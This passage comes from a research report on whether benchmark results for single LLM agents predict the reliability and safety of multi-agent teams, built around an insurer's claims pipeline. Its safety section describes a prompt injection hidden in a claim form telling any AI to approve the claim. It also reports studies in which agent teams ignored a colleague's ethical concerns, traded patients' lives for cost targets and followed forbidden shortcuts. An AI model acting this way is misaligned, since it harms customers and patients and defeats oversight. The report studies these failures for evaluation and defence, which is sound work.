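or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest of the pass rates. For the insurer the limits are 80% and 95%. The system scores 80% if no two agents ever fail on the same claim, and 95% if all four fail on the same ones, perhaps those where a house has two policies. A result of 86% is therefore no evidence of trouble at the handoffs. The limits say much less about weaker agents: for four agents at 75%, the lower one is zero.

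### Inputs that no tester wrote

In the assembled system, some of the intake agent's records are wrong, and others are correct but worded in a way that the coverage agent never met in its test. Let *p* be the share of intake records that are correct, *c* the coverage agent's accuracy on those, and *r* the share of incorrect records from which it still reaches the right decision. The two agents together are right with probability

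*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*

| How the coverage agent behaves | Calculation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as in its test, but never recovers from a bad record | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
| As accurate as in its test, and rescues 40% of bad records | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 | 92.25% |
| Rescues 40% of bad records, but scores only 85% on correct, unfamiliar ones | 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.40 | 82.75% |

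Multiplying the two scores gives 90.25%, which is too low for the second case and too high for the third. Because 95% of the records are correct, a one-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the system's score as much as a 19-point drop in the rescue rate. A drop in *c* from 95% to about 93% cancels the benefit of rescuing 40% of the bad records.

The vendor's benchmark measured neither *c* nor *r*. To estimate them, the vendor would have to test the coverage agent on records that the intake agent wrote, including those with mistakes.

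### Agents that make the same mistakes

A vendor worried about the coverage agent might run three copies and take the majority decision. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now suppose that on half the claims two of the agents copy the first, so all three give the same answer. The vote adds nothing on those claims, so overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.972 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.936, and the error rate rises from 2.8% to 6.4%.

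Agents can agree on a wrong answer without copying one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two agents in a handoff on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with code. When both agents used the same small model from the French company Mistral, the first failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were unrelated. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

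The second agent may have inherited some of those failures from the first. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when the agents never saw each other's work. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures. Using a different company's model made no consistent further difference, and both agents still failed 79% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some tasks are presumably hard for any model of that size. The insurer's agents fail much less often than these did, so the overlap between their failures might be larger or smaller.

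When agents fail on the same tasks, they are less useful as backups for each other, but a chain that needs all of them to succeed fails less often than it would if their mistakes were independent. Multiplying the two agents' pass rates predicts that both would pass 38% of the tasks, but both actually passed 60%. An evaluator who multiplies scores will therefore tend to underrate a chain of similar agents and overrate a panel of them.

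Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a safer calculation for a vendor that has scored all its agents on the same tasks. The vendor counts how often each pair and each trio passed together, then works out the lowest system score consistent with those counts. In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, the counts for single agents and pairs showed that all four passed together on at least 25% of the tasks. Adding the trios raised that minimum to 41%. The actual figure was 53%, so the method is cautious. The insurer couldn't use it, because four separate percentages don't show which claims each agent failed.

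### Errors that spread

In a chain of four, a mistake by the intake agent can reach only three others. It can travel much further when agents share a memory. Suppose the insurer runs hundreds of copies of the coverage agent, and each copy leaves notes for the others about how it read an awkward clause. One copy writes a wrong note. If *m* other copies read it, and each adopts the error with probability *q* and writes a similar note of its own, the first error leads to *mq* new ones on average. Those lead to (*mq*)² more, and so on. As long as *mq* is below 1, the expected total is

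1 + *mq* + (*mq*)² + … = 1/(1 − *mq*)

With four readers and a 20% chance of adoption, *mq* is 0.8 and one error becomes five on average. With six readers, *mq* is 1.2 and the sum has no limit, so the error can spread until there are no more copies to reach. If the copies adopt errors independently, about 63% of wrong notes would still die out by chance, so a short trial could easily miss the danger.

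A vendor could measure *q* by showing one agent some wrong notes, but *m* depends on how the insurer sets up the system. Near the threshold, even a good estimate of *q* leaves the total number of errors uncertain. With four readers, a *q* of 0.15 turns one error into 2.5, while a *q* of 0.24 turns it into 25.

Agents also correct one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors cascade between agents, includes this in a model where the share of agents in error, **s**, changes at each step according to

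**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*)**s**(*t*)

Here β is the rate at which agents adopt errors, δ is the rate at which they correct them, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a table showing which agents can influence which. Errors grow if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ, where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius, measures how connected the network is. If every agent influences *m* others, ρ(*A*) equals *m*. Doubling *m* therefore does not change whether errors grow if the agents also correct mistakes twice as fast. The model reproduced the rapid spread seen in highly connected groups of agents and the slower build-up in decentralised ones.

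The same reasoning applies to unsafe behaviour. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inventing a forbidden shortcut and following one that another agent has already started on. An agent can be very unlikely to invent a shortcut but quite likely to follow one. A benchmark that starts every task with a clean history measures only how likely the agent is to invent one.

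### Properties that only a group has

A single agent could make any of the errors above, but some failures, such as collusion, need a group. Yang and colleagues give another example, quorum manipulation, in which an attacker influences enough voters to decide the outcome. How well a panel of agents resists this depends on how many votes a decision needs and how many of the voters rely on the same document, neither of which is part of any agent's score.

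A majority vote can also be more biased than the individual agents. Suppose each agent refuses 50% of borderline claims from one suburb and 60% from another. If three agents vote independently, the majority refuses 50% and about 65%, and with eleven agents it refuses 50% and about 75%. Voting cancels out the agents' random differences but keeps a bias they share. A vendor that tested one agent and accepted its 10-point gap would therefore have approved an eleven-agent panel with a 25-point gap.

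Agents that discuss a case don't vote independently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors and arrive at a false consensus. Suppose three agents, each right 90% of the time on its own, speak in turn, and the later two always follow the first. The panel is then also right 90% of the time, but its unanimous verdict looks like much stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

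*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, adds that changing only the order in which agents speak can change the result. It concludes that a system's safety depends more on how the agents are arranged than on anything about the agents themselves. That seems too strong, because the arrangement determines how many agents an error reaches, but how readily each one adopts the error also depends on the agent.

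Two agents that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a short proof. Suppose one of the insurer's agents can change the bank details on a claim, and another can release money to whatever account is on file. Neither can pay a stranger, but together they can. In Spera's notation, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are two capabilities, *f* is a forbidden one, and the system has the rule

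{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

Neither an agent with only *u*₁ nor an agent with only *u*₂ can reach *f*, but a pair that holds both can. This result depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, two agents with safe capabilities would stay safe when combined.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old, and companies have long divided duties among their staff for the same reason. The more useful part is the test that follows from it, in which the vendor lists every minimal combination of capabilities that leads to something forbidden, then checks whether the agents together have all the capabilities in any of them. Making the list can take a lot of computation, but each check is then quick. The test works only if someone has written down all the rules. Spera examined 900 records of tasks that needed several tools and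 found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on more than one capability. The figure doesn't measure how many of these steps are dangerous.

### When results for the parts do carry over

Engineers routinely build reliable systems from separately checked parts, so the insurer's argument must work under some conditions. Software engineers usually state those conditions using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they certify only that a part guarantees *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption *A*. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), for example, an agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations.

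Two parts fit together if the guarantee of the first covers everything that the second assumes. If the intake agent guarantees complete and accurate records, and the coverage agent guarantees correct decisions on such records, then the pair will make correct decisions. We can know this without running them together. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies the method to ordinary software. AI agents work out a contract for each function in a program, and a formal checker tests the functions against their contracts. This process has found bugs in real device drivers that a checker working on the whole program at once could not find.

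The insurer's agents can send a claim back, so each relies on the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts, in which every agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations. Despite the circularity, this works for rules that forbid something, because the first agent to break such a rule would have to do so while all the others were still keeping theirs, which its own contract does not allow.

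Writing a contract for each agent can expose a fault before any test does. In the earlier example, the coverage and fraud agents each left the identity check to the other. The fraud agent's contract would have to list "someone has checked the customer's identity" as an assumption, and an engineer would see that no agent's contract guarantees this.

Bhardwaj and colleagues set four conditions for joining two agents under contract. For the intake and coverage agents, they are:

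- **Matching formats:** the intake agent produces the kind of record that the coverage agent accepts.
- **Met assumptions:** the intake agent's guarantee, together with any rule about the handoff, covers everything the coverage agent assumes.
- **Consistent rules:** the intake agent has no permission to do something that the coverage agent's rules prohibit.
- **Safe recovery:** if the intake agent breaks a minor rule and corrects itself, its record still meets the coverage agent's assumptions.

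These four conditions are enough if the agents always keep their contracts. If they keep them only with some probability, multiplying the probabilities requires a fifth condition: once a handoff meets its rule, the second agent's success must not depend on how the first agent did its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their experiment to test this, and the shared failures suggest that it often doesn't hold. The handoffs also need their own probabilities. If each of the insurer's three handoffs has a 95% chance of preserving what the next agent needs, the guaranteed figure for the chain drops from 81% to 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

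Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, avoid the independence condition by using the chain rule of probability. For three stages, the chance that all succeed is

*p*₁ × *p*₂|₁ × *p*₃|₁₂

where *p*₂|₁ is the second stage's success rate on cases where the first succeeded, and *p*₃|₁₂ is the third's on cases where both did. This is always true, but the tester has to measure each later stage on the successful output of the earlier ones. For the coverage agent, that is the number *c* above, which the vendor's benchmark left out. Bensalem and colleagues apply the rule to three layers of safety checks around a single agent, and they regard extending it to several agents as the most important unfinished work.

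Two results from autumn 2026 go further by limiting what agents can do, whatever they decide. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that guarantees for separate tools, such as one for payment and one for booking, can combine into a guarantee for both. If the tools are also isolated from the agent, the combined guarantee holds however the agent behaves. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives conditions for a whole pipeline. For instance, an agent can't gain authority as work passes along unless someone grants it separately, and the system must carry out exactly the action that was approved.

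The insurer could use both. A contract on the payment system could prevent it from paying more than the policy limit on any claim, even if all four agents are wrong. But the contract couldn't ensure that the customer was owed the money.

### Why plain-language handoffs are hard to put under contract

The coverage agent's contract would assume an accurate record. Software can check that the record contains a date of loss in the right format, but not that the date is correct. If an intake agent recorded a customer's guess about the date as fact, the record would still pass. Yang and colleagues point out that each exchange between agents can be valid even when a summary omits the origin or purpose of information needed for a later decision.

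When an assumption fails, the guarantee that rests on it fails too. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts that weaken gradually, so that a slightly inaccurate record reduces reliability only slightly. That requires a way to measure how much two texts differ in meaning, and they say no existing measure is good enough for this. Two records that differ by a single "not" can have opposite meanings even though their wording is nearly identical.

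An agent's guarantees are also hard to write down, because an agent can often do its job in several ways, whereas a function that adds up an invoice has one right answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing contracts for business agents, defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a qualified refusal to decide or a referral to a person. The next agent has to handle every outcome in that class, including an insurance coverage decision that reads "probably, if the freezer was in the house".

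Using a language model to turn such requirements into formal ones doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, models translating plain English into a formal planning language got the grammar right 96.1% of the time but the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. The reviewers have very little confidence in those exact figures, which come from a single benchmark, and current models may do better. If the translation gets the meaning wrong, a formal checker can still confirm that a system satisfies the wrong requirement.

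Even with perfect specifications, checking several agents at once is much harder than checking one. Dantas and colleagues explain that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method for solving it is known. When agents can't see one another's reasoning, no method can determine in every case what they could achieve by acting together. Both multi-agent studies in the review avoided the difficulty by treating the whole system as one machine. The reviewers still list contracts between agents as an open problem.

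*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) predicts, rather than proves, how strongly an error will affect a multi-agent system's final output. The researchers ran the same question through a group of agents with and without a planted error. For each agent, they measured how much the error changed what it read and how much that changed what it wrote. They then combined these measurements along the path that the work followed to predict the effect on the final output. Across six arrangements of agents and three base models from the Qwen family, the predicted and measured effects ranked the test conditions with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the rankings are identical. A regression that predicted the effects directly scored 0.47.

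A tester can learn a good deal about a system from results for separate agents by measuring how each agent responds to the others' errors as well as how often it is right. But Yu and colleagues predicted how far an error would change the output, not how often the final answer would be wrong, and their tasks were questions with known answers. They also measured the agents working together, so a vendor that tests each agent alone would lack the data to make the same prediction.

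## Evidence on whether task performance carries over

Kim and colleagues, whose four team arrangements appear earlier, ran the most comprehensive experiment so far on how task scores change when a team replaces a single agent. Their single agent does the whole task, which for the insurer would mean handling a claim from the customer's form to the payment. The insurer's four scores of 95% each come from an agent doing only its own part, so the insurer would have to test one agent on whole claims before applying the study.

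### Six kinds of task

The experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable being GPT-5. Each worked alone and in independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, normally with three workers. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. All used the same prompts and tools and about the same amount of computation, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. Otherwise, a team could have scored higher simply because it used more computation.

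The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
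| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Centralised teams of agents raised the score on Finance Agent from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent teams lowered the score on PlanCraft from 57% to 17%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

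The traces suggest that the tasks differ so much because some are easier to divide among agents. For a question about a company, one agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third to the crafting, and used up its budget on messages. The insurer's chain is more like the Minecraft task, since nobody can check a customer's cover before someone has read the form.

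### What a single agent's score predicts

Two benchmarks that are about equally hard for a single agent can produce very different scores for a team. A single agent scored 35% on Finance Agent and 34% on Terminal-Bench, while centralised teams scored 63% and 28% respectively.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern when they fitted an equation to all 260 results. Three of its terms are

0.250*P* + 0.040*A* − 0.236*PA*

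where *P* is the single agent's score and *A* reflects the number of agents, both in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted score as long as 0.040 − 0.236*P* is positive. It reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%. Below that level a team should help, and above it coordination should cost more than it gains.

The rule gave the right direction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. That count compares the single agent with the best of the four teams, but a company has to choose its arrangement before it sees the scores. Using the average of the four teams' scores instead, the rule is right in 13 combinations. Each score also comes from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

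The statistical support is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The study calls the loss of benefit its most robust finding and cites a *p*-value of 0.004, corrected for the small number of benchmarks. That figure belongs to the term 0.250*P*, which means only that teams tend to do well where a single agent does well. The term for the loss of benefit, −0.236*PA*, has a *p*-value of 0.105 under the same correction, so chance could explain it. The rule may also fail for weak models. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of small models did steadily worse as researchers added agents, perhaps because the models were too weak to use one another's work.

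The full equation is much better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. For combinations left out of the fitting, it identified the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores (cross-validated R² = 0.373). An equation can rank arrangements correctly and still predict their scores poorly, for example by putting every score 20 points too high. A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%. Adding the single agent's score to an intermediate version did not improve the fit (R² was 0.363 before and 0.358 after).

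The equation also failed to pick the best team arrangement for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. For each model, the equation chose the hybrid team and predicted a score of 56%, but the hybrids scored between 39% and 44%, and another arrangement did better. Alone, the three models scored 45%, 36% and 34%, while their best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%, so ranking the models by their single-agent scores would have revealed almost nothing about the teams.

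A single agent's score can't replace a test of a team of agents, but it can help a company decide whether a team is worth trying, since an agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement.

### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues used the traces to estimate error amplification, or how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams. They suggest that an orchestrator catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer, while in an independent team no agent does this.

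Across the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the 17-fold figure does not mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. In the equation, the main coefficient for error amplification is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.658). The researchers also used one amplification figure per arrangement for every model and benchmark, so the equation can't easily separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the arrangements, such as the number of messages. The insurer could reasonably prefer a design in which something checks each record, but it shouldn't expect a fourfold drop in errors.

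### A test in customer service

All six benchmarks give an agent a task to complete without talking to a user. But many agents serve customers, who supply information late and ask for things that policy forbids. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They compared one agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser. They published their plan in advance, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models, and limited how much text each system could generate.

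The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With the limit on text removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text as the single agent typically did. The main reason to expect a team to help was that it might make fewer wrong changes to the database, but it did not measurably reduce them. It also often ran out of budget or failed to act.

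The team also had a design fault. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so a better team might have lost by less. The results also depended on the simulated customer, since switching to the benchmark's default simulator turned the tie into a 10-point lead for the team. The result is still a warning for the insurer, because four separate benchmarks would miss handoff errors such as a garbled order to the database agent.

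### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in multi-agent systems by reading traces. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and six of them, each tested on a different benchmark, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces, then labelled a set of more than 1,600. Human annotators agreed closely on the categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

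The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. The first is faults in the system's design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification. The second is misalignment between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. This group accounted for roughly a third of the failures. The third is poor checking of the result.

That third can't be read as the share of failures that a single agent would have avoided, because the study had no matched runs in which one agent did the same tasks. An agent that disobeys its instructions might also do so alone. A language model did most of the labelling, and *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that model judges can give different causes for the same failure. The measured rate also depends on how failures are defined. Kim and colleagues, who built on this taxonomy, recorded coordination failure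 rates of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrids.

Later work has found some of the same problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking the evidence passed to them. A third case did not fit any single category. *MAESTRO* found that the typical failures depended on the underlying model, so failure shares measured on GPT-4o may not hold for current systems.

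The taxonomy also comes from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur only when agents have separate owners and private data, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could do what it needs.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

A panel of agents that debates a question gets several attempts at it, so comparing the panel with a single attempt by one agent favors the panel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this bias. When the single agent also got several attempts or a matching budget, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt, 53 became ties or losses.

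In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, debate made a panel of five agents less accurate. A majority vote on the agents' opening answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% after the debate. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of when this happens. Let *a* be the chance that a round of debate turns a wrong agent right, and *b* the chance that it turns a right agent wrong. Debate then lowers accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is above

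*a*/(*a* + *b*)

That threshold can be low when the evidence is misleading. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), teams of three models, one of them GPT-5.6 Luna, voted before and after a round of debate. Of 232 teams that began with the wrong answer, 11 switched to the right one, while 55 of 232 that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Applying the formula to whole teams gives a threshold of 0.047/(0.047 + 0.237), or about 17%, so debate would have lowered accuracy in any group where a larger share of teams started out right. The researchers had selected evidence that fooled one of the models, so debates about ordinary evidence should go better.

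Agents with different documents have more to gain from talking, since each can tell the others something new. The insurer's agents are partly in this position, because the intake agent has the customer's form and the coverage agent has the policy. But agents still have to pass on the right facts and use them properly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among agents running on the same open-weight model, the agents' debates did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

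Unanimity is weak evidence that a panel is right. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that when debates on engineering questions stopped as soon as everyone agreed, 17.4% of the answers were wrong.

A much higher figure circulated in November. According to VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), Outshift, a unit of Cisco, staged debates among five-agent teams, and three-quarters ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. Outshift sponsored the article and develops tools for coordinating agents. The article doesn't give the number of debates, the models used or the topics, and Outshift doesn't appear to have published the study. The article links to Cemri and colleagues, but for the separate claim that a third of failures come from misaligned goals. Wrong agreement is a real problem, but the insurer can't use the 75% figure to judge how common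 it is, because a set of very hard questions could produce that figure even if debate did no harm.

### Large teams and reliable checkers

Some much larger teams succeeded in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems for almost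 a year, has questioned whether OpenAI's effort was independent of that work.

In their scaling study, Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about seven for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. They suggested that large groups might face fundamental barriers.

A reliable checker could explain part of the difference. If each agent has a chance *p* of finding a proof and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

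1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, each agent's chance of finding a correct proof, is one in a thousand, at least one of ten agents succeeds about 1% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always does. A checker can then pick out the correct proof even if thousands of agents are wrong, but a majority vote would almost certainly choose a wrong answer or none.

But a checker can help only if the team has produced the right answer somewhere. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of debates between agents, examined 100 failed debates. In 17, the correct answer came up but the team did not select it, so a good checker could have corrected the result. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini three runs at each of 89 tasks and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, which is the score a perfect checker would get by choosing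 among the runs. One agent solved 38 tasks, a medium-sized team 47 and a large team only 39.

Having a checker can't explain all of the scaling study's results, and how well the task divides seems to matter at least as much. Every kind of team did worse than one agent in PlanCraft, even though the game determines whether an agent has made the item. On Finance Agent, where no program could confirm an analysis while the agents worked, every kind of team did better than one agent.

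The way agents share their work also affects how well larger teams perform. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains from adding agents, up to 128, in a system with no orchestrator. Agents publish their findings to a shared store and cite the messages they use, and none has to finish an assigned job. The researchers attribute the poor results of earlier large teams to agents reading too much of one another's output. Their system also tolerates agents dropping out. On one benchmark with an 80% dropout rate, eight agents scored 22%, while a single agent scored 2%.

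OpenAI's run also differed in budget from the scaling study, which held computation fixed. OpenAI also had its agents work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, so the Navier–Stokes proof was a success among several attempts. Nobody can tell how much the interaction between agents contributed without a matched run of agents that couldn't communicate.

The insurer can reliably check the arithmetic of a payout, but not whether the customer's freezer was full when the power failed.

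## Evidence on whether safety carries over

A team of agents can finish its work and still do harm. The insurer's four agents might settle a claim correctly but send the customer's bank details to a stranger, or they might pay a fraudster whose documents looked genuine. Vendors also test single agents for failures like these, but as with task scores, good results may not hold when the agents work together.

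A successful attack on a team doesn't answer that question, because it might have worked just as well on one agent. A tester also has to know how much interaction between the agents contributed to the result. The four-part classification by Yang and colleagues, introduced earlier, is based on that contribution.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a claim form, telling any AI that reads it to approve the claim. The first two rows of the table show what happens to that form as it moves through the insurer's system, and the other two need different examples.

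| Kind of failure | Example | What happens if a tester removes the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The fraud agent reads the form itself and obeys the instruction | The failure stays about the same |
| Amplified | The intake agent obeys the instruction and records the customer's identity as confirmed, and the other three agents trust the record | The failure remains but does less damage |
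| Created by combination | The coverage agent tells a caller which valuables a policy covers, and the payment agent tells the same caller the address, so a burglar learns where the jewellery is | The failure disappears |
| Definable only for a group | The insurer requires two independent approvals for large payments, but the fraud agent simply copies the coverage agent | The question no longer makes sense |

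A thorough test of the fraud agent would find the inherited failure. A test of the intake agent would find the amplified failure but understate the damage. Separate tests of the coverage and payment agents would miss the burglar, because each agent gave an answer it was allowed to give.

Few studies make the comparisons needed to separate these kinds. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied inherited or amplified effects, for which a tester can run the same attack on a single agent, but only six did. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a team, but not whether being in a team contributed to the attack's success.

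The audit also found 36 works on effects with no single-agent counterpart. This set overlaps with the previous one because some works study several effects. To test for these effects, the tester has to keep the same group of agents and change the relation being studied, for example by cutting one line of communication. Twelve of the 36 works did this.

Twenty of the 44 works recorded full traces, but only one used them to map explicitly which events depended on which. A trace can show that one agent read a hostile message and that another later made a payment, without showing that the message caused the payment.

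### The same models alone and in teams

Several studies from 2026 test the same model both alone and in a multi-agent system. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks in which making money conflicts with behaving well. Ten involved writing consulting proposals, each based on a case in which a US regulator had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and the real lender in the case had pursued them through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software. A model judge scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using principles from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its models.

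With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The single agents' proposals averaged 2.92 points more for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores and which single agents made more often. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who marked 74 of the proposals also gave the single agents higher scores, 0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

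The traces suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. When an agent raised a concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Single agents also wrote some harmful proposals, but milder ones, so the multi-agent setup amplified a failure that already existed.

The size of the gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and on one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same on the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

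*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models, most of them newer. The two studies share several authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. The team had a manager agent that divided up the work and eight programmer agents that could not message one another. Each combination of model and arrangement had about 30 runs.

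In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible because 28 patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 on average. Each program therefore had to trade patients' lives against money. The other task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, which tended to be more popular.

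On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model did alone. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 points for Opus 4.1, and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other four models dropped by 12 to 17 points. A vendor that used the drop on one task to choose a model for the other could have chosen the one with the largest drop.

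Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model judge read the sepsis traces and recorded whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it missed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. The judge had access to each run's outcome when it labelled the trace, which may have influenced the labels. The same explanation also worked much less well for the news task.

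This is also amplification, because a team moves further towards saving money than a single agent facing the same trade-off. An insurer creates a similar conflict when it tells four agents to pay valid claims and hold down costs. Each agent could do its own job properly and assume that someone else was responsible for treating the customer fairly.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where they remained 8 points short.

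### A strong agent that relies on a cheaper one

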